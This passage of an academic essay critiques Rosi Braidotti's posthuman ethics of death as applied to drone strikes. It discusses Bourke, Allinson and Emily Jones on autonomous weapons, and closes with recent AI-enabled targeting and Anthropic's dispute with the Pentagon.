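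Braidotti's model of affirmation is Édouard Glissant, the Martinican poet and philosopher (pp. 132-133). The slave trade separated people from their languages, and colonial rule imposed European ones. Glissant responds with creolisation, the mixing of languages and cultures that began among people whom the trade had forced together. In an earlier essay, *Affirmation versus Vulnerability* (Braidotti, 2006), Braidotti draws on him to argue that people who have lost a fixed origin can create "multiple forms of belonging".

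Glissant's example shows that affirmation need not be evasive. He opens *Poetics of Relation* in the hold of a slave ship, from which crews threw chained captives into the sea. But the example also shows that affirmation can take generations, and that survivors and their descendants have to do the work, as they did in forming Creole cultures. These cultures helped people live through slavery, and perhaps resist it, but ending it took revolts and laws.

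### A death inflicted by someone else

Hanafin, Connolly and Glissant are mostly concerned with what people can make of a harm. A drone strike raises the earlier question of whether anyone should inflict the harm at all, which Braidotti's theory of death barely addresses. Impersonal death comes to everybody, so the concept doesn't distinguish a woman who dies at ninety from a grandson whom a missile kills in the same week. Braidotti even writes that death as a process, from the ego's restricted viewpoint, is "of no significance whatsoever" (p. 137). She means this to counter narcissism, but it could also reassure an officer who selects targets for drone strikes.

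She also gives up the usual ground for objecting to killing by refusing to treat the worth of life as self-evident. She calls life "an acquired taste" (p. 133) and remarks that some people kill in the name of a "Right to life", presumably thinking of violence against abortion clinics. But extrajudicial executions are illegal because they violate the right to life, and a few pages earlier Braidotti had quoted the charge that drone strikes are extrajudicial executions.

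Her work contains material for a better answer. If people's deepest wish is to die in their own fashion, a missile strike prevents it. In the 2006 essay, she defines unethical behaviour as behaviour that "denies, hinders, and diminishes" a subject's *potentia*, the capacity to act freely and form relations, and killing destroys that capacity completely. She adds that people who harm others lose freedom and self-awareness themselves.

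This last claim is the weakest of the three. Some drone operators have suffered badly from what they did, but others presumably have not, and their victims died all the same. The other two ideas explain what is wrong with killing someone, but they don't provide a rule against it. An officer can reply that the target was about to bomb a market and that one death preserved the *potentia* of fifty other people. Braidotti has no principle that limits such trades, so her ethics cannot rule out the reasoning she attacks earlier in the chapter, in which the healthy life of some populations requires the death of others.

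Critics trace the difficulty to her monism, the theory of reality underlying her ethics. If relations come first and bodies are only passing forms of a single living matter, they argue, it becomes hard to say that one body has violated another, because violence requires an attacker who is separate from the victim. Blurring boundaries is not always liberating, since invaders and rapists also ignore them. Critics also complain that by treating all living things as subjects, she neglects the moral capacities that set humans apart. Those capacities matter for drones because, of everything involved in a strike, only the people can refuse to carry it out.

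The objection about boundaries goes too far. In the 2006 essay, Braidotti insists that her monism leaves room for conflict and even "violent disagreements" between subjects. She also gives bodies limits, which people discover through fear, illness or nausea when something becomes "too much". But she treats these limits as thresholds to negotiate. That suits a person finding out how much change they can bear, but a person targeted by a missile has no chance to negotiate.

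Braidotti adopts Spinoza's monism, but he held that each thing strives to go on existing and that only an outside cause can destroy it. She places death inside the subject, as "the inhuman within us" (p. 134). Her view may be wiser about death in old age, but Spinoza's is more useful here because it better describes a drone strike.

### Claims, compensation and revenge

Braidotti anticipates the charge that she is ignoring violence. She writes that affirmative politics "does not deny the reality of horrors, violence and destruction" (p. 122), and she calls for a collective "refusal of horror and violence" (p. 130).

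She gave a fuller version of this reply in the 2006 essay, before she wrote about drones. There she argues that people need to work through pain. Trauma harms them partly by keeping them stuck in a "rigid, eternal present tense", in which they return to the event again and again. In her view, they can start to move again through ethics, turning loss into a bond with others and pain into compassion. This is a plausible account of recovery, and it shows that she does not deny horror.

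Braidotti's request to injured people is harder to accept. She asks them to suspend "the quest for both claims and compensation" and recognise that "Why me?" has no answer. In support, she cites Lyotard and the Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi on suffering too great for any payment to match. They are right that payment can't match such suffering, but it doesn't follow that people should stop making claims. A murder trial can establish who was responsible and prevent them from killing again, even though it can't make up for the death.

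"Why me?" also has an answer more often in war than in the accidents among Braidotti's examples, because people choose and approve the target of a drone strike. In what American officials called "signature strikes", operators attacked people because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing their names. Braidotti describes the "de-personalization of the event" as the ultimate ethical challenge for those who suffer it, but in a signature strike the attackers have already depersonalised it. The victim's family is more likely to need the government to name the dead and admit who gave the order than to depersonalise the death further.

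Her example of affirmation in politics supports this. She praises Nelson Mandela and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission for turning hatred into something more livable. But the commission invited victims to testify, made amnesty depend on full disclosure, and recommended reparations. It gave up a good deal of punishment, which angered some families, including that of the murdered activist Steve Biko, but it did not ask victims to give up their claims. It also held its first hearings in 1996, two years after apartheid ended, whereas people living under a drone campaign are still under attack.

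Injured people can also refuse compensation and still press their claims. Earlier in the chapter, Braidotti mentions the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo as representatives of universal human rights (p. 114). One wing of that movement refused government money for the children whom Argentina's dictatorship had abducted and killed, and kept demanding trials. The refusal fits Braidotti's suspicion that money is a poor answer to such a loss, but she wants injured people to suspend demands like the one for trials.

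Braidotti's advice works better when it is addressed to the powerful. She argues that only people who have suffered an injury can choose not to retaliate. Telling this to a village under drones would put the burden on the people with the least power to end the war. But the United States had been hurt too. Its drone campaigns grew out of the war it declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a government that followed her ethics would have been slower to kill in response. She doesn't draw this conclusion herself, although the attacks are one of her main examples of senseless pain. Her ethics would still restrain only a state that kills in anger. Officials who calmly approve names on a list, believing they are preventing the next attack, could agree with everything she says about resentment and still order the strike.

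## Military technology in Braidotti's later writing and in work that builds on it

Braidotti discusses drones for several pages in *The Posthuman*, but in her later work she usually gives them a sentence. In *Posthuman Critical Theory* (2016), an essay on how philosophers should respond to the posthuman condition, she writes that armed unmanned vehicles "confront us with new ways of killing and dying". The remark comes in a list, just after genetically recombined plants and computer viruses.

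In the essay, Braidotti extends the term necropolitics to attacks by Islamist extremists and to Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. In 2013 she had mainly used it to mean a way of governing. Breivik governed nobody, so if the term covers him, it means little more than mass murder.

In March 2017 Braidotti gave the Tanner Lectures at Yale, published as *Posthuman, All Too Human*. She asks her audience to consider the destruction of bodies, populations and the environment by "industrial-scale warfare led by drones and other unmanned vehicles". Most of this repeats *The Posthuman* and her 2007 essay, but the claim that drones lead this warfare is new. It was wrong in 2017. Drone strikes had killed thousands of people by then, but the wars in Syria and Yemen had killed far more, and drones had caused only a small share of those deaths.

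In her first Tanner lecture, Braidotti discusses necropolitics without nearly all the specifics she gave earlier, such as Gaddafi's convoy, the strikes in Pakistan and the lawyers watching the video. A page before, she spends a full paragraph on laboratory-grown meat, including the fall in the price of a burger from $325,000 to just over $11. She moves straight from drones to refugees drowning in the Mediterranean. Her essay "The Contested Posthumanities" (2016) and the second Tanner lecture are mainly about the future of the humanities.

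Braidotti makes a new point about war in *A Missing People*, a conversation with the curator Maria Hlavajova from around the time of the Brexit vote. Discussing Rob Nixon's book *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, she complains that environmentalists concentrate on recycling and overlook what American wars do to the earth, and she claims that wars and bombardments damage the planet far more than anything else. That is surely wrong, since farming and burning fossil fuels have destroyed much more. But the environmental damage done by war strengthens her 2013 claim that necropolitics is planetary, because somebody does decide to bomb a forest or an oil refinery.

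Braidotti's later books, *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019) and *Posthuman Feminism* (2022), have less room for military technology. They start from a convergence, which Harvard GSD described in 2019, between the fourth Industrial Revolution and a human-caused sixth mass extinction. War fits awkwardly into either half, because a drone strike is a deliberate killing, while people pursue an industrial revolution mostly for profit and extinction is mostly a side effect.

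Braidotti was still addressing the subject in February 2019, when she gave a lecture called *Necropolitics and Ways of Dying* at the Sonic Acts festival in Amsterdam. But she and her hosts now seldom mention weapons when they present her work. An abstract on the Auerbach Institute's website lists environmental devastation, new technology and growing inequality as the changes she thinks philosophy must face. In October 2025 she spoke in Geneva on a panel about "Planetarised Humanity". ABC Radio's *Can 'planetary civics' save us from techno-catastrophe?* (2026) introduces its interview with her as a conversation about technology and climate change, without mentioning war.

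Braidotti probably always treated drones more as an example than as a subject. She illustrated the politics of death with suicide bombers in 2007 and with refugees at sea by 2017. She largely left other scholars to work out what her philosophy implies for weapons.

### The military's own posthumanism

In *Killing in a Posthuman World*, a chapter for a 2014 collection on Braidotti's work, the Birkbeck historian Joanna Bourke argues that the posthuman "was spawned within the military complex" and that armies have been quicker than philosophers to see its uses.

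Braidotti values difference, flexible networks and a self without fixed boundaries. Bourke finds the same vocabulary in the publicity of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which advertises a "heterogeneous" mobile network, "transient addresses" and a "Bio-Revolution" that will help soldiers. The agency's projects include an undersuit for carrying heavy gear and prosthetics that work through brain-machine interfaces. Some of the resemblance is only verbal. Engineers call a network heterogeneous when it connects different kinds of equipment, and this use of the word implies no view about the nature of the self.

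Bourke's best evidence concerns the drone pilot's body. Matt Martin, an experienced pilot of conventional warplanes, learned to fly the Predator at a console where he felt no wind or turbulence. His instructor yelled at him to feel the aircraft anyway, and approved only after Martin crouched forward during a landing, as if he were in the cockpit and trying to see over the nose. Bourke concludes that the posthuman military does more to extend the subject than to eradicate it.

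This helps answer a question that Braidotti left open in 2013, whether the man who flies a Predator from a computer room counts as a pilot. On Bourke's evidence he does, and if the aircraft extends his body, then firing the missile is his act. Yet Martin also recalled that killing "had not been quite real" and compared it to watching football on television, so the link extended his reach without making him feel the full weight of what he did.

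Bourke also documents a closer tie between universities and combat than Braidotti's survey does. In 1999 the US Army and the University of Southern California set up the Institute for Creative Technologies in a $45 million partnership. It developed *Full Spectrum Warrior*, a game that the army used to train infantry and that civilians could play at home. The institute estimated that more than 75,000 soldiers had trained with its technologies by 2011.

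This damages the hope that posthuman thought resists war by its nature, since an arms agency can also want hybrids, networks and a human who is no longer at the centre. Bourke sees "a very real crisis in posthumanist thinking and practice", but she ends by urging scholars to follow Braidotti, on the grounds that liberal humanism is dead and nobody can go back to it. She reaches this conclusion too quickly. Earlier in the chapter she worries that autonomous machines undercut humanitarian law, because that law depends on a human agent who answers for lethal decisions, and she can't easily defend the law while rejecting the humanist idea behind it.

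Braidotti has a reply to the charge in *Posthuman Critical Theory*, where she denies that the posthuman is "intrinsically liberatory" and argues that when capitalism dissolves boundaries, it only accumulates more of the same for profit, with no ethical change. She could make the same argument about an army. The reply is consistent, but it leaves her ethics as the only basis for opposing war, and that ethics has no firm rule against killing.

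The military has also probably not displaced the human. Bourke notes that drone operations stream directly into the offices of the Secretary of Defense and the President. A network that lets a few officials watch and kill people on another continent makes those officials more central. Braidotti could fairly say that this is traditional sovereign power with better technology, and that it has little in common with her idea of a relational self.

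### Race and the people under the aircraft

Bourke adds that race, class and gender shape the military posthuman, because poor insurgents with "beaten-up trucks" get none of the enhancements. Jamie Allinson, a political scientist, centres his argument on race in "The Necropolitics of Drones" (*International Political Sociology*, 2015). His main case is an attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in February 2010. A Predator crew in Nevada watched three vehicles for hours and took the passengers for Taliban, partly because the men stopped to pray. The crew also played down reports of children. Helicopters then fired on the convoy, which was carrying civilians. Lauren Wilcox, who studies the same attack in *Embodying algorithmic war*, puts the number of dead at 23.

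Allinson uses the record of the crew's conversation to argue that a racial distinction already shaped how they read the evidence, so that ordinary behaviour looked hostile because of who was doing it. He considers drone strikes necropolitical because the power that kills also determines which populations it may kill and whose deaths count as a loss.

Allinson's account is much closer to Mbembe than Braidotti's is. He also gives a reason why some people end up at the bottom of her "degrees of humanity", which she does not, and he shows it operating in a particular strike. Braidotti's wider view has one advantage here, since her idea of an assemblage suits an attack in which a drone crew watched and helicopter crews fired. But that idea only identifies the participants and doesn't explain why they all saw an enemy.

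Race can't explain every such mistake. In April 2011 a Predator strike in Afghanistan killed two American servicemen after their own side mistook them for insurgents, so poor video and a readiness to see enemies can be enough to cause one. But Americans rarely died that way. Race may better explain which populations have to live where these errors are likely than why any single error happens.

Emily Jones, Sara Kendall and Yoriko Otomo summarise two studies of gender and targeting in their introduction to *Gender, War, and Technology* (2018), a journal issue that recommends Braidotti's chapter on the inhuman. Matilda Arvidsson, who also reads the Uruzgan transcripts, finds that the crews relied on digital identification and visual cues in a deeply gendered way. Kristin Sandvik argues that assumptions about masculinity make certain men seem more targetable or less worth saving. Braidotti,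 though a feminist philosopher, says almost nothing about gender's role in targeting in her pages on drones.

In *Drones, Swarms, and Becoming-Insect*, Wilcox expects future armies to think of their fighters as swarms, and warns that insect metaphors will become "technologies of racialisation". Braidotti had been using insects since the 1990s to imagine bodies and sexuality beyond the human norm. The comparison may be liberating when people choose it for themselves, but it can also be imposed on them, as when Rwandan broadcasters helped to prepare a genocide in 1994 by calling Tutsi cockroaches.

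### Jones on autonomous weapons

Emily Jones, an international lawyer at Newcastle University, has applied Braidotti's philosophy to weapons in more detail than Braidotti has. She did so in *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) and in her doctoral thesis, *Cyborgs, Gods and Post-Capitalist Futures*, and returned to the subject in her book *Feminist Theory and International Law* (2023).

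Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want to stop machines from killing without human control. Jones objects that people and machines already decide together whom to kill, and that a debate about machines acting alone leaves this out. In a signature strike, for example, machines gather phone intercepts, location data and aerial footage, and help to predict whether somebody belongs to a terrorist organisation. A person then judges whether there is enough evidence to justify an attack. Because a human approves the strike, the ban would not apply to this process.

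The Patriot air-defence system shows the same problem from the operator's side. A human can be "on the loop", in the phrase Braidotti borrowed from *The Economist*, and still control very little. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries that soldiers were supposed to be supervising shot down a British and an American jet. On Völkerrechtsblog, the law professor Fleur Johns discusses Jones's book and quotes a US Army psychologist who thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such complex automation reliably.

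Jones also distrusts the word "fully" in proposals to ban fully autonomous weapons. Hardly any state wants a weapon it cannot control, so governments can support a ban without giving anything up. If they set the threshold for "fully autonomous" high enough, the ban will not cover anything they plan to deploy. This is her best argument, because it explains how a treaty could be adopted and still change nothing.

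Her argument about enhanced soldiers is weaker. She fears that armies may create autonomous weapons by enhancing people, and cites exoskeletons and an experiment in which researchers recorded the brain activity of six pilots and used electrical stimulation to help novices learn to fly. A ban on autonomous machines would not cover a soldier in an exoskeleton, but a court can still try him, so this gap is less serious than the one around signature strikes.

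Jones sympathises with the campaign for a ban but wants much wider regulation that also covers civilian technology. Her main model in the thesis is a non-binding resolution on robotics that the European Parliament passed in February 2017. It proposed a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence, a licence requiring designers to include kill switches, and possible legal status for some robots as "electronic persons". She likes its attention to many kinds of machine but sees a large gap. The resolution would forbid users to turn a robot into a weapon, but it doesn't address companies that build robots as weapons.

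Jones wants the law to prevent machines that kill from being made, and to recognise that humans and machines may sometimes share responsibility for an outcome. Both proposals have problems. The first conflicts with her argument that the line between civil and military technology cannot hold because so many technologies can kill. A rule against killing machines needs some such line, or it will apply to cars and mobile phones. The line can be useful even if it is blurred, just as speed limits are useful although driving at 51 km/h is barely more dangerous than driving at 50.

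Sharing responsibility with a machine is riskier, because it has no money of its own and prison would not punish it. Jones's thesis documents how corporations have used their legal personality to claim rights while avoiding liability, and giving an armed robot legal personality could let its makers do the same. Here Braidotti's earlier demand for somebody who can answer for a death is a better guide than the newer legal proposal.

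The idea of "meaningful human control" may offer a more modest remedy. It is central to the international negotiations that Machiko Kanetake examines from feminist perspectives in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Jones points out that governments leave the phrase vague, but a treaty could define it as requiring that the person approving an attack have the time, information and authority to refuse. This definition would cover some of the partnerships between people and machines that worry Jones, without requiring anyone to decide where automation ends and autonomy begins.

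Jones goes beyond Braidotti most clearly in her politics. She accepts the call for affirmation but finds it hard to apply to weapons that kill people from ever further away, and says affirmation doesn't supply the "necessary modes of action". She turns to xenofeminism, a movement that wants to seize technology for feminist ends, but criticises its manifesto for ignoring the military. She combines both with an explicit anti-militarism directed at the arms economy. States spent about $1.6 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and companies can profit twice from an invention, first by selling it to the military and then to everyone else. Her anti-militarism still leaves room for women who take up arms against their oppressors.

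This commitment gives Jones an answer to a problem that Braidotti only touched on in her comparison with the Enola Gay. The French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer argues that if a human hand makes killing more dignified, then the piloted bombing of Hiroshima respected human dignity more than a robot's strike on a legitimate target would. He uses this absurdity to argue against a ban, while Jones uses it to oppose militarism, since war violates dignity whoever does the killing. Braidotti also condemns the horror of war, but she never identifies the arms industry as the opponent as directly as Jones does.

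Johns makes two criticisms of Jones. The first is that using posthuman theory as a tool for better regulation restores the hierarchy the theory attacks, with a clever human in charge of a useful object. This matters only to people who already hold the theory, and a treaty that saved lives would be worth some inconsistency. The second, more damaging criticism is that by looking for new rules, Jones makes it seem that the law does not yet cover these weapons, when commercial law and treaties such as NATO's already help manufacturers like Raytheon make and sell them. Repealing some of those rules might achieve more than adding new ones.

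Jones answered in *Theory as Practice in International Law* (2023) that she refuses to choose between reforming international law and dismantling it. She argues that lawyers have a duty to challenge their field from inside and outside. That is a reasonable position for a lawyer, but she doesn't say which of the laws protecting arms companies should be removed first.

### Recent wars

In 2013 Braidotti assumed that drones were mostly expensive aircraft flown by rich states from a safe distance. In the war in Ukraine both armies have used huge numbers of cheap drones, often with operators close enough to the front for the other side to hunt them. Jones's account of targeting has proved more accurate than Braidotti's, in which lawyers and analysts carefully check each strike. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* quoted an Israeli officer who spent about twenty seconds on each target marked by an AI system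 called Lavender, mainly to check that it was a man; the army denied using AI to identify terrorists. The podcast *War Machines feat Stop Killer Robots and PAX* (2026) mentions reports of AI-enabled targeting in Iran, which campaigners had linked to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to agree a binding treaty by 2026. The podcast also covers the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As The Next Web explains in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation. "Assemblage" aptly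 describes a system that joins soldiers, software and a private company, but it doesn't show who can overrule whom, and in this case the state penalised a supplier that tried to set limits.
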